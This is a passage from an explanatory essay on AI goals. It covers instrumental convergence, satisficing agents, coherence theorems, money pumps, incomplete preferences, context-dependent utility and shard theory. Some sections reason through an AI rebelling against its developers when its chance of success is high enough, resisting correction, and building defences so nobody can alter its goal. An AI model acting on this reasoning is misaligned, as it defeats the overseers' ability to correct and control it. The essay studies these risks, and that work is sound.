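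In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) doubts that training would produce such ceilings. He argues that a utility function covering the whole world is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort. Therefore, if training produced a function with a hundred pieces, at least one piece would probably gain from a little more energy. This is a conjecture about what training tends to find, and he supports it with reasoning rather than measurements.

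The agent may also spend its spare money on reducing uncertainty. Suppose it wants to maximise the probability that it has ten of each good, and there is an 8 per cent chance that it fails because it has miscounted or someone steals from it. Each 10 it spends on checks and guards halves that chance. Spending all 70 brings it down to about 0.06 per cent, and the agent would still pay for another halving. It is like Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could put extra energy into making sure the car was red, and build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

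The size of the solar system would not by itself give such an agent a reason to leave Earth alone, although some people hope it would. Yudkowsky calculates that a machine surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.00000005 per cent of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this with asking a man who has $170 billion for $77. The man can easily afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to pay. Because the machine would lose so little, even slight concern for people would be enough to make it leave the gap, provided that the concern was of the right kind.

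### Agents that stop at enough

Designers could instead tell the agent that a 99 per cent chance of success is good enough. It would then pay for three halvings, reducing the chance of failure from 8 to 1 per cent, and leave 40 unspent.

Yudkowsky objects that such an agent might build another machine that maximises the chance of success, since this would also meet the 99 per cent standard. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares the agent to a very lazy person who can create a hard-working servant. The objection is strongest for an agent that dislikes effort, because the machine would save it work. An agent that takes the first good-enough plan might never consider building one, but its rule doesn't forbid this, so people would have to rely on the order in which it happened to think of its options.

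Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their argument about adding satisfied and unsatisfied wants is a simplification. Their underlying claim is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. Yudkowsky's example is the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning would be possible, but no simpler.

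Another approach is to have the agent want things of which too much is as bad as too little. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), the cyberneticist Ross Ashby thought that achieving a goal normally means keeping many connected variables within limits, rather than pushing one as high as possible. Living things do this with temperature, water and salt, and biologists call it homeostasis.

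*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) turned the idea into a scoring rule. An agent gets 1 point for each unit it consumes. If its internal level is more than 10 units from the target, it loses 10 points for every unit of difference. At 15 units above the target, the penalty is 150 points, and consuming another 5 units would earn 5 points but raise the penalty to 200.

An agent with wants like these would harm itself if it spent its spare 70 on more of the same goods. It might still spend the money on keeping its levels steady, as people do with insulation, so the problem of certainty comes back. A limit on the agent's total energy use would work better, since guards and checks need energy too, but it would also have to cover any machines the agent built.

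The agent also has to follow the rule. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small language models from 2024 in simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. In one simulation, the models divided up to 10 units a step between two stocks that began at 110 and 120. Each extra unit earned less as a stock grew, and letting the stocks drift apart incurred a penalty. The models saw every score separately. They often did well for tens of steps and then began to maximise one objective at the expense of the others, although this lowered their scores. Models this old are poor evidence about current systems, but the result shows that an agent given a balanced objective can still pursue it badly.

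Heylighen argues that real situations involve too many interacting variables for any physical computer to evaluate a complete utility function, and that this rules out the usual account of convergent instrumental goals. This does rule out a perfect maximiser, but an agent can see that a bigger battery would help it without working out everything else it wants, just as Pollock's rover can plan without preparing for every possible situation.

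A more hopeful argument is that an agent's many goals will hold one another back. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) proposes giving an agent several competing goals. As the agent pursued one goal, its ability to suppress the others would weaken, so no goal could dominate for long and a badly specified one would do limited damage. The agent with square roots doesn't spend everything on A because it also wants B, but a bigger budget would help it get more of both. Competing goals therefore protect outsiders only if at least one of them gives the agent a reason not to take what outsiders have.

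### When other people's welfare is one of the wants

Mowshowitz writes that power is useful for any goal it does not directly contradict. The exception matters because an agent that cares about other people may have to hurt them to gain power. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is an everyday example of this conflict.

Suppose the agent with square roots could double its budget of 100 by taking another 100 from its neighbors, who would lose 20 units of welfare. Its utility from goods would rise by about 5.1, so it would refuse if it gave each unit of the neighbors' welfare a weight above about 0.25. If it already had 1,000, another 100 would add only 1.9, and a weight of 0.1 would be enough to stop it. The agent with the plain sum gains 100 however rich it is, so it would refuse only with a weight above 5.

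Diminishing returns therefore make a small theft less tempting to a rich agent, but a large enough prize can still outweigh its concern for others. If the agent with square-root utility could go from 100 to a million by doing the same harm to its neighbors, it would refuse only if the weight on its concern for them were above 60. The agent that needs only ten of each good can never get more than 20 units of utility from goods, so any weight above 1 would stop it from doing this much harm, however large the prize.

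We therefore can't tell much about how an agent will treat other people from how many things it wants. It is more useful to know whether their welfare is one of those things, how much weight the agent gives it, and whether its other wants can be satisfied.

Even selfish wants, such as an AI's desire for a high score on its work, can restrain an agent if they are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends that developers satisfy such wants as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. Stable societies similarly try to make sure that people can get food honestly, because nearly anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. In one imagined case, an AI will not give up a guaranteed reward for a gamble with more than a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. If it trusts the developers to keep rewarding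 it, it has no reason to rebel unless it is almost certain to succeed.

Redwood Research also considers an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent wants that are easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambition. Once the developers have satisfied the easy wants, ambition has much more influence over what the AI does, but the AI still has something to lose. Suppose having its easy wants satisfied is worth 90 to the AI, achieving its ambition is worth a further 10, and a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. It should then rebel only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If the two values were swapped, the threshold would be 10 per cent. If the developers had left all its wants unsatisfied, it would have nothing to lose, and any chance of success would be enough. Redwood Research does not expect this method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, which could be nearly certain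 of winning.

An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. Tarsney leaves such preferences out of his analysis but accepts that they could make an agent unlikely to seek power even when doing so would maximise its expected utility.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI's concern for people might not lead to a good outcome for them. They imagine an AI that devotes a millionth of the universe's resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other wants could also distort its concern for people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to edit them. Even an AI with every human value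 except a liking for novelty might repeat the same excellent day forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. The cases are good reasons not to rely on a small, vague concern for people that an AI happens to pick up in training, but weaker reasons to doubt an AI that gives great weight to what people actually want, including their wish to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could build such an AI in principle but doubt that current training methods can do it.

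## Can an agent with inconsistent preferences be exploited?

An agent can combine many wants in one utility function only if its preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea can't give the three drinks scores that match her choices. Many writers on advanced AI think that such inconsistencies put an agent at a disadvantage, and that a capable agent would therefore remove them and end up pursuing a single consistent goal. That goal might still include many wants, but the agent would weigh them all on one scale.

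### Four axioms

The argument relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles, where a sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome. Thornley lists its four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In plain words, they are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
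- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a pear, it also prefers a coin toss between an apple and an orange to a coin toss between a pear and an orange.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the risk of C is small enough, but not if the risk is large enough.

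Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences satisfy all four.

The axioms also let us work out the utilities. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome to a week in Vienna, and Vienna to a week at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, then offer her a choice between Vienna for certain and a gamble between Rome and home. If she is indifferent when the chance of Rome is 70 per cent, Vienna has a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between Vienna and home is then worth 0.35, so she should prefer a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Rome and otherwise home. She need not do this arithmetic herself, as long as her choices fit it.

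### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

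In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky repeats an example from Omohundro. Someone who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis.

An agent can lose out in this way even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky describes a woman with eight apples and one orange. She swaps all the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another for three. She ends up with one orange and five apples, because she gave four apples for each orange and got only two or three back when she traded one away.

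The same can happen to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. Suppose he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 machine that would save three people. If he had bought the machine instead, he would have saved two more people and had $900,000 left. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if a life had roughly the same price in every department, even if he hates pricing lives.

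Omohundro argued in 2007 that only an agent that maximises expected utility is safe from losses like these. On this view, a capable agent will notice that it is losing something it values and repair its preferences. For example, if the agent in the money pump stopped preferring C to A, it would rank A first, B second and C third, and turn down the trader's first offer.

An agent can avoid this money pump through foresight alone. Suppose it knows about all three offers, and the trading ends as soon as it refuses one. It can predict that if it has B, it will pay to swap B for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, which it likes less than C. So it pays one cent for C, refuses the next offer, and ends up with something it prefers to what it started with.

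Philosophers have designed money pumps that work even on agents who foresee every offer. An agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it. But if its preferences are circular, it will at some point have to turn down an option it strictly prefers.

### Is it worth being consistent?

Some successful organizations have cyclic preferences. Suppose the three members of a company's board rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Presumably few people exploit these cycles, or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

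To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, have the right goods, and want to exploit the agent. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from lies, threats, or a trader who knows more about the goods. Developers might therefore protect an agent better by teaching it to recognize fraud than by removing every circular preference. Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. He adds that a machine much more capable than people may look consistent to them because they can't spot its inconsistencies.

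An agent with circular preferences may even see repairing them as a mistake. Suppose the agent in the money pump builds a successor that ranks A above B above C. The successor will pay a cent to swap C for A. But the original agent prefers C to A, so it will think the successor has paid for a worse outcome.

A capable agent is therefore unlikely to become perfectly consistent just to avoid money pumps. But if it often trades with clever rivals, it has good reason to remove the circular preferences they are likely to find.

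### Options an agent cannot rank

The theorem requires preferences to be complete as well as free of circles. Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and calls this a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar comes with the egg.

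A utility function cannot represent such a gap as a tie. It would have to assign the album the same number as the egg, and also the same number as the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility as the egg plus a dollar, but the person prefers to have the dollar.

Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited in this debate shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences must lose out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are about losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding needless losses with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

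In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue for all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. The case for continuity is also weaker because an agent can violate it without a guaranteed loss. Such an agent may pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and pay the same cent if the risk is a thousand times smaller. That may be foolish, but the cent does make the agent slightly safer.

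Critics reply that Thornley's title, *There are no coherence theorems*, goes too far. Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some respect to avoid a particular kind of self-defeating behavior, and there are many such results. In the discussion of Thornley's piece, one critic says he needs a stronger case against completeness itself. Even so, those who expect capable agents to have complete preferences need to show that incomplete preferences leave an agent worse off.

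### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that has gaps in its preferences but is safe from money pumps. The agent is a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the first vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the second vetoes the reverse. Both would agree to swap a plain cheese pizza for either, or either for a pizza with both toppings.

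The committee accepts a trade only if it makes no member worse off. If the members also care about money, no series of trades can return the committee to its original pizza with less money. The committee has no hidden preference between pepperoni and mushroom, and keeps whichever it has.

Wentworth shows that a large enough committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. His argument leaves out uncertainty, but Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* proves a related result for gambles. Dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms gives an agent a set of expected utilities instead of one.

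Wentworth's real-world example is a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, but what a market will buy depends on which traders have become rich, so the same prices can lead to different purchases. In general, no single utility function describes the market's choices. If a capable agent could work like this, it might have several final goals and never measure them all on one scale.

### Why a committee might merge

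Wentworth later changed his mind. A committee with vetoes can't be money-pumped, but it can miss gains that every member would welcome. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell imagine John and David sharing a pizza. Someone occasionally offers them a different pizza, and either can veto the swap.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
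| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, John vetoes the swap, even if accepting it would have led to an offer of pepperoni. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes that swap.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank all five toppings in one order, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

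Whether the contract benefits both John and David depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on 10 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 20 others they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Under the contract, David gains 2 units of utility on each of the 10 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 20. John gains 30 units overall, but David gains nothing, so he has no reason to sign.

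They can fix this by tossing a coin to decide whether David gives up his veto. On average, they then swap anchovy for pepperoni on only 10 evenings. They eat as much anchovy as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 10 evenings, and each of them expects to gain 10.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees like this have reason to keep making such contracts until they behave like a single agent with one utility function. The same would apply to a single agent with gaps in its preferences if it could bind itself or change its own program. They also argue that if real markets have not merged in this way, someone could get rich by arranging the contracts.

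They admit that their argument needs more work. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely. John and David also plan far ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they judge each swap, which would be odd for a single mind. This combination makes more sense if a designer or training process chooses a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

### Remembering what one turned down

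Thornley thinks that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses without filling them. He proposes that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has turned down. Suppose a man swaps the egg for the album. A trader then offers to take the album and give him back the egg without its stand, which he likes less than the egg with its stand. He refuses because he could have kept the egg with its stand. Refusing doesn't go against any of his preferences, since he has none between the album and the egg without its stand.

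If he looks ahead, he can avoid missing gains too. Suppose he knows he can later swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Keeping the egg would mean passing up something better, so he swaps it for the album. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that a committee following this rule would accept anchovy as a step toward getting pepperoni, so it would not need a contract.

Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replies that the man can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will offer him the egg and a dollar for the album, taking the album gives him an even chance of ending up with the album or with the egg and a dollar. If he prefers that gamble to the egg, he should swap. If he has no preference, he can swap or keep the egg without making a mistake.

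Another participant thinks that keeping the egg would still be a mistake. If the man takes the album and accepts the later offer if it comes, he will never end up with something he likes less than the egg, and half the time he will have something he likes more. It seems that he should always prefer a gamble like that. Thornley answers that this principle would itself make preferences run in circles. To see how, suppose someone draws a ball from an urn to decide what three tickets win:

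| Ticket | Red ball | Blue ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Egg | Album | Egg and a dollar |
| Y | Egg and a dollar | Egg | Album |
| Z | Album | Egg and a dollar | Egg |

Y wins something better than X if the ball is red, and never anything worse. In the same way, Z is better than Y if the ball is blue, and X is better than Z if it is green. An agent that followed the principle would prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, so a trader could lead it around this cycle and charge it for each swap.

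If each color is equally likely, the three tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so it is natural to treat them as equally good. Francis and Gustafsson defend a similar principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. They argue that a rational person must prefer the left box. Other philosophers think an agent with gaps in her preferences may take the right box, because however the coin landed, she would not prefer the contents of the left box.

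*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule for comparing whole plans and proves that an agent with incomplete preferences will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain if it follows the rule and its preferences contain no cycles. The proof covers decisions with uncertain outcomes and puts no limit on how many choices the agent faces.

One worry is that each choice would fill a gap in the agent's preferences, so that after many choices it would behave as if they were complete. Petersen imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen proves that some gaps will always remain for an agent that keeps meeting options it had never thought of.

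An agent with gaps therefore need not lose anything, as long as it looks ahead and remembers what it has turned down. But it may have no reason to protect its gaps, because filling one, unlike taking Gandhi's pill, would lead only to choices the agent already finds acceptable. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He hopes to build agents with a gap between staying on and being shut down. These agents would not give anything up to bring about either, but they might let the gap disappear.

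### Any behavior can look consistent

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raises a different objection, which applies even to agents with complete preferences: any behavior maximises some utility function. As the research group AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an agent might value the history of everything it does above every other history. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the course of events in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. Yet the robot isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense, and it has no use for money or power.

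The agent in the money pump may also have been getting what it wanted. It might like having C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and consider three cents a fair price for the variety. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started, with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her. We can't call a series of trades a loss without knowing something about what the agent wants.

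Ronny Fernandez replies in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that Shah's argument is sound but overlooks how useful a description is. A utility function is informative only if it is shorter than other descriptions of the agent's behavior. The robot's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches. But a single sentence saying that a program has the goal of winning at chess lets us predict a great deal about thousands of games.

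Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the case for consistency puts pressure on agents to become consistent, even if it doesn't logically rule out any behavior. This seems right for an agent that already cares about results. If it wants paperclips and finds that it has paid three cents for nothing, it can make more paperclips by changing how it trades. Training can also push an agent toward consistency, because an agent rewarded for later results will usually score badly if it keeps returning to where it started.

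In both cases, the pressure comes from the agent caring about results, which the theorem does not assume. Tarsney and Gallow disagree about whether to assume that an unknown agent cares about results when predicting what it will do. Even an agent that cares only about results may have no preference between some of them, such as having the egg and having the album.

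## Is an agent whose goals change with context less capable?

An agent can have consistent preferences every time it makes a choice and still want something different an hour later. For example, a man goes out for ice cream, then loses interest as soon as he has it in his hand. Another man wants ice cream all afternoon and has the money for it, but never works out that he could go to the shop. The 2026 essay *AI agents have contextual utility functions* distinguishes between these two failures and treats only the second as a lack of ability, because the first man got what he set out to get.

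The essay replies to the argument that a superintelligent machine with slightly wrong goals would almost certainly destroy humanity. That argument assumes the machine would want the same things in every situation. If its goals changed with context, it might lose interest in its plan halfway through. That possibility is reassuring only if such a machine is likely to exist, and it matters for the wider debate only if the machine could also be highly capable.

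### Utility that depends on context

The essay replaces the ordinary utility function with a function of two things:

U(o, c)

Here o is an outcome and c is the context in which the agent evaluates it. If the context never affects the evaluation, the agent is "monomaniacal" in the essay's sense. An agent that prefers paperclips to staples in the factory and staples to paperclips in the office has context-dependent goals.

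The context includes anything that can affect what the agent wants. Two copies of an agent may look at the same room and want different things because they remember different pasts. The context can include things the agent can't detect, such as someone opening a panel on a robot's back and changing its software, or a cosmic ray altering its memory.

The essay then argues from numbers. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent rates each one either 0 or 1. There are 2³ = 8 ways to do this. If the agent can use different ratings in each of four contexts, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways, and only eight of them use the same ratings throughout. With n outcomes, k possible ratings and m contexts, the share of utility functions that ignore context is:

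kⁿ ÷ k^(n × m)

With three outcomes and 100 contexts, this probability is less than one in 10⁸⁹. A network starts training with random settings, so the essay concludes that its goals will almost certainly depend on context at first. The essay adds that there is no particular reason for training to remove this dependence.

### Which goals does training find?

Training doesn't pick a utility function at random, so counting the possible ones doesn't show which kind it is likely to produce. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize this kind of reasoning when it is used to argue that AI systems will secretly plot against people. Their objection applies equally to an argument with a more hopeful conclusion.

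They point out that counting would also wrongly predict that neural networks do badly on anything new. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. There are more than a trillion ways to answer the other 40, and only one is entirely right. Yet trained networks often do well on questions they have never seen. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) defends one explanation, that networks favor simple functions.

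A bias like this can easily outweigh the greater number of utility functions that aren't fixed. If training were 10,000 times as likely to find any one of the eight fixed utility functions as any one of the other 4,088, it would find a fixed one about 95 per cent of the time.

It is less clear which kind of agent is simpler. The essay argues that agents that merely react are simpler because they don't need an accurate model of cause and effect. This is plausible for a short task. But in a town with 1,000 junctions, an agent that only knows which way to turn at each one needs up to 1,000 rules for each destination, while an agent that can plan with a map needs only the destination's name. Training does sometimes produce planners. For example, the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan without a built-in planning procedure.

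The number of goals an agent has also depends on what one includes in an outcome. Suppose a woman wants hot drinks in winter and cold drinks in summer. Her ranking of drinks changes with the weather, but a single permanent wish to be comfortable explains both rankings.

If an outcome can be a whole history, some fixed utility function fits any agent, even the robot that twitches at random or an agent whose goals seem to change often. But we would have to know everything the agent will do before we could write that function down.

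We learn more from what the agent does in one context about what it wants in another. The woman might buy an ice-cube tray in January because she already cares about being comfortable in July. If the agent in the factory would melt down the office's staples to get more wire, its goals really do change when it moves between the office and the factory.

### Two agents on the same path

In the essay's main example, two agents learn to get from A to D by the shortest route, which goes through B and C. One agent, the planner, wants from the start to reach D and works out the route. The other, the follower, wants only to reach the next point, so its goal is B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both agents make the same moves and get the same rewards, so training does not favor the planner.

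The essay draws from this a "Generalized Orthogonality Thesis", which holds that an agent's preferences, and how stable they are over time, are independent of its intelligence and performance. This extends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to goals that change.

The example shows that agents with very different wants can perform equally well, but these two do so only because nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the path from B to C, and another path leads from B through E to D. The planner still wants to reach D, so it has a reason to try the other path. The follower wants to be at C, which it can't reach. If it wanders to E, where it has never been, its training hasn't given it a next step to want.

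A planner that still wants D can work out what to do in a place it has never seen, while the follower might, with luck, carry over a useful habit from similar places. However, the essay points out that the planner might turn out to want something else in unfamiliar places.

This advantage grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of a surprise that training did not cover. If a single surprise is enough to stop the follower, it will finish about 12 per cent of the time. If the planner can get around nine surprises out of ten, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. Developers who include enough surprises in training will therefore tend to select agents that can keep a goal in mind.

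Nate Soares makes a similar argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He counts an agent as wanting something if it keeps returning to the same target despite obstacles, and he makes no claim about what the agent feels. People don't normally think of a blender as wanting to blend apples, but it would be natural to talk that way about one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

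Soares argues that an agent needs this persistence to succeed at long tasks, because nobody can foresee every obstacle. If the agent switches to a new target at each obstacle, it will rarely reach its original one. He adds that the target need not be the one its developers intended, just as evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented birth control.

Critics of Soares reply that being able to pursue a goal is different from having one. A chess program plans well, but it does nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board. A system that is good at finding ways to achieve one goal may be just as good at finding ways to achieve a different one when someone asks for it.

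Soares's argument therefore supports keeping the same goals for as long as a task lasts, but not for the agent's whole life. A builder may spend two years on a school, getting around strikes and bad weather, and then put the same effort into a hospital. She would be a bad builder if she lost interest in every building halfway through, but changing projects after finishing one doesn't make her less capable. However, a machine that cared about a project for only two years could do a great deal of harm in that time.

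The essay also supports its thesis by arguing that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's own goals, an agent can become more intelligent by switching to easier goals. But a student who fails her chemistry exam and then decides that she wanted to fail has not become any better at chemistry, so the argument shows only that the definition is poor.

### Shards, lollipops and cheese

The essay draws on shard theory, a research program that tries to explain how learning agents acquire values from rewards. A shard is a part of a neural network that influences behavior when certain contexts activate it. In an example from *Shard Theory*, Udell's 2022 overview, a baby happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sweetness strengthens the brain activity that came just before, so the next time he sees a bright red disk like it, he is more likely to reach for it. Over the years, many simple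 responses like this combine into larger ones that apply in more situations.

On this view, different situations bring out different wants in an adult, who may act on present wants to keep another want from taking over later. A student may turn down a prestigious law school because she dislikes her own selfish streak and expects a career in corporate law to make it worse. A man who drinks too much may avoid walking past a bar because he knows that seeing it would make him want to go in.

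Udell therefore describes shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent too limited to store a complete one, rather than as an alternative to utility functions. If an agent could resolve conflicts between its shards perfectly, it would behave roughly as if it were maximising a single blend of them. A person who resolves them badly may alternate between binge drinking and avoiding bars. This counts against the essay's thesis, because it suggests that an agent's goals become more stable as it gets better at resolving conflicts between them.

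*Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses shard theory to reach a conclusion closer to the essay's. It treats values as influences on decisions in particular contexts and argues against thinking of intelligent systems in terms of permanent final goals. But it calls for research into which kinds of training make agents more consistent. Udell himself thinks shard theory will probably turn out to be wrong.

Some experimental evidence points to goals that change with context. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze-solving network with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested that network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them.

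The network's choice depended partly on the layout. A simple statistical model used only three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the point of choice to the cheese in a straight line, and from the point of choice to the cheese in steps. It correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would.

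The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. A fixed goal could explain much of the network's behavior, since an agent that always valued both the cheese and the corner, and disliked walking, would also go for the cheese more often when it was close. But such an agent should respond to how far it has to walk, not to how near the cheese looks.

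The researchers also found 11 channels, or groups of internal signals, that tracked the position of the cheese. By raising one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network, they could often send the agent to a place they chose, although this worked less well far from the usual route to the corner. The network could therefore use the same maze-solving skill to reach different targets. This supports the essay's claim about ability at a given moment, but each maze was a short task, so the result is only weak evidence about agents whose goals change during long projects.

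### Red days and blue days

The man who saves by day and gambles by night wastes money on locksmiths, and a simple example shows how large such waste can be. Suppose an agent has ten wooden blocks and can paint all of them in a day. On odd days it wants the blocks to be red, and on even days it wants them to be blue. It paints all ten red on the first day, all ten blue on the second, and so on for ten days. It could instead have painted five red and five blue on the first day and left them alone:

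| Over ten days | Repaints every day | Keeps five of each |
|---|---|---|
| Days of work | 10 | 1 |
| Coats of paint | 100 | 10 |
| Daily counts of red blocks, added up | 50 | 50 |
| Daily counts of blue blocks, added up | 50 | 50 |

If each goal is to have as many blocks of its color as possible over the whole period, repainting the blocks and keeping five of each color serve both goals equally well. But keeping five of each leaves the agent nine free days, when it could make two more blocks a day and paint one red and one blue. It would then end up with 14 of each color, while repainting never gives it more than ten of either.

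The arrangement is unstable, however. On the second day, the agent wants blue blocks and sees five red ones. If nothing stops it, it will paint them blue. So if the agent wants the arrangement to last, it has a reason on the first day to restrict what its later selves can do, perhaps by locking the paint away or changing its own program.

The agent would meet its first-day goal even better by painting every block red and destroying the blue paint, because the daily counts of red blocks would then add up to 100. On the second day it would have the same reason to destroy the red paint. Whether the agent compromises between its goals or one goal prevails, the blocks stop changing color and the agent begins to look like one with fixed goals.

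The agent has no reason to make the colors permanent if it cares only about how the blocks look today, or if its two goals concern different blocks. It also has no reason to do so if it wants the colors to alternate, as a shopkeeper wants a new window display each week, but then it has had one lasting goal from the start.

According to the essay, an agent is unlikely to try to make its present preferences permanent, partly because its behavior would be hard to set in advance for every possible situation. The agent might also see the way its goals change as part of its identity and want to protect that pattern. But if it did so on both red days and blue days, keeping the pattern would itself be a lasting goal.

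The agent that repaints its blocks is as good a painter as any other and gets exactly what it wants each day, but after ten days less of its work remains. The essay's thesis is therefore plausible for skill at a particular moment, but not for what an agent can achieve over a long time when its goals compete. Money pumps exploit the same kind of waste, but this agent wastes its work even without a trader.

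The essay also argues that a superintelligent machine would be unlikely to transform the universe for some alien purpose. As it changed the world, it would meet situations less and less like those in its training, so its goals would probably change and its efforts might largely cancel out. People might even be able to change its goals by changing its surroundings, without having to outwit it.

An agent's changing goals cancel out its efforts only if later goals lead it to undo what it did for earlier ones. If the agent cuts down a forest to make red paint, it won't replant the trees the next day just because it now prefers blue. Resources would be useful to it on both days. An agent with shifting goals could still pursue many convergent instrumental goals, and it could use whatever it had gathered for one goal to pursue the next. Changing goals do make an agent harder to predict, but they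 don't make it safe.

### Does an open world require changing goals?

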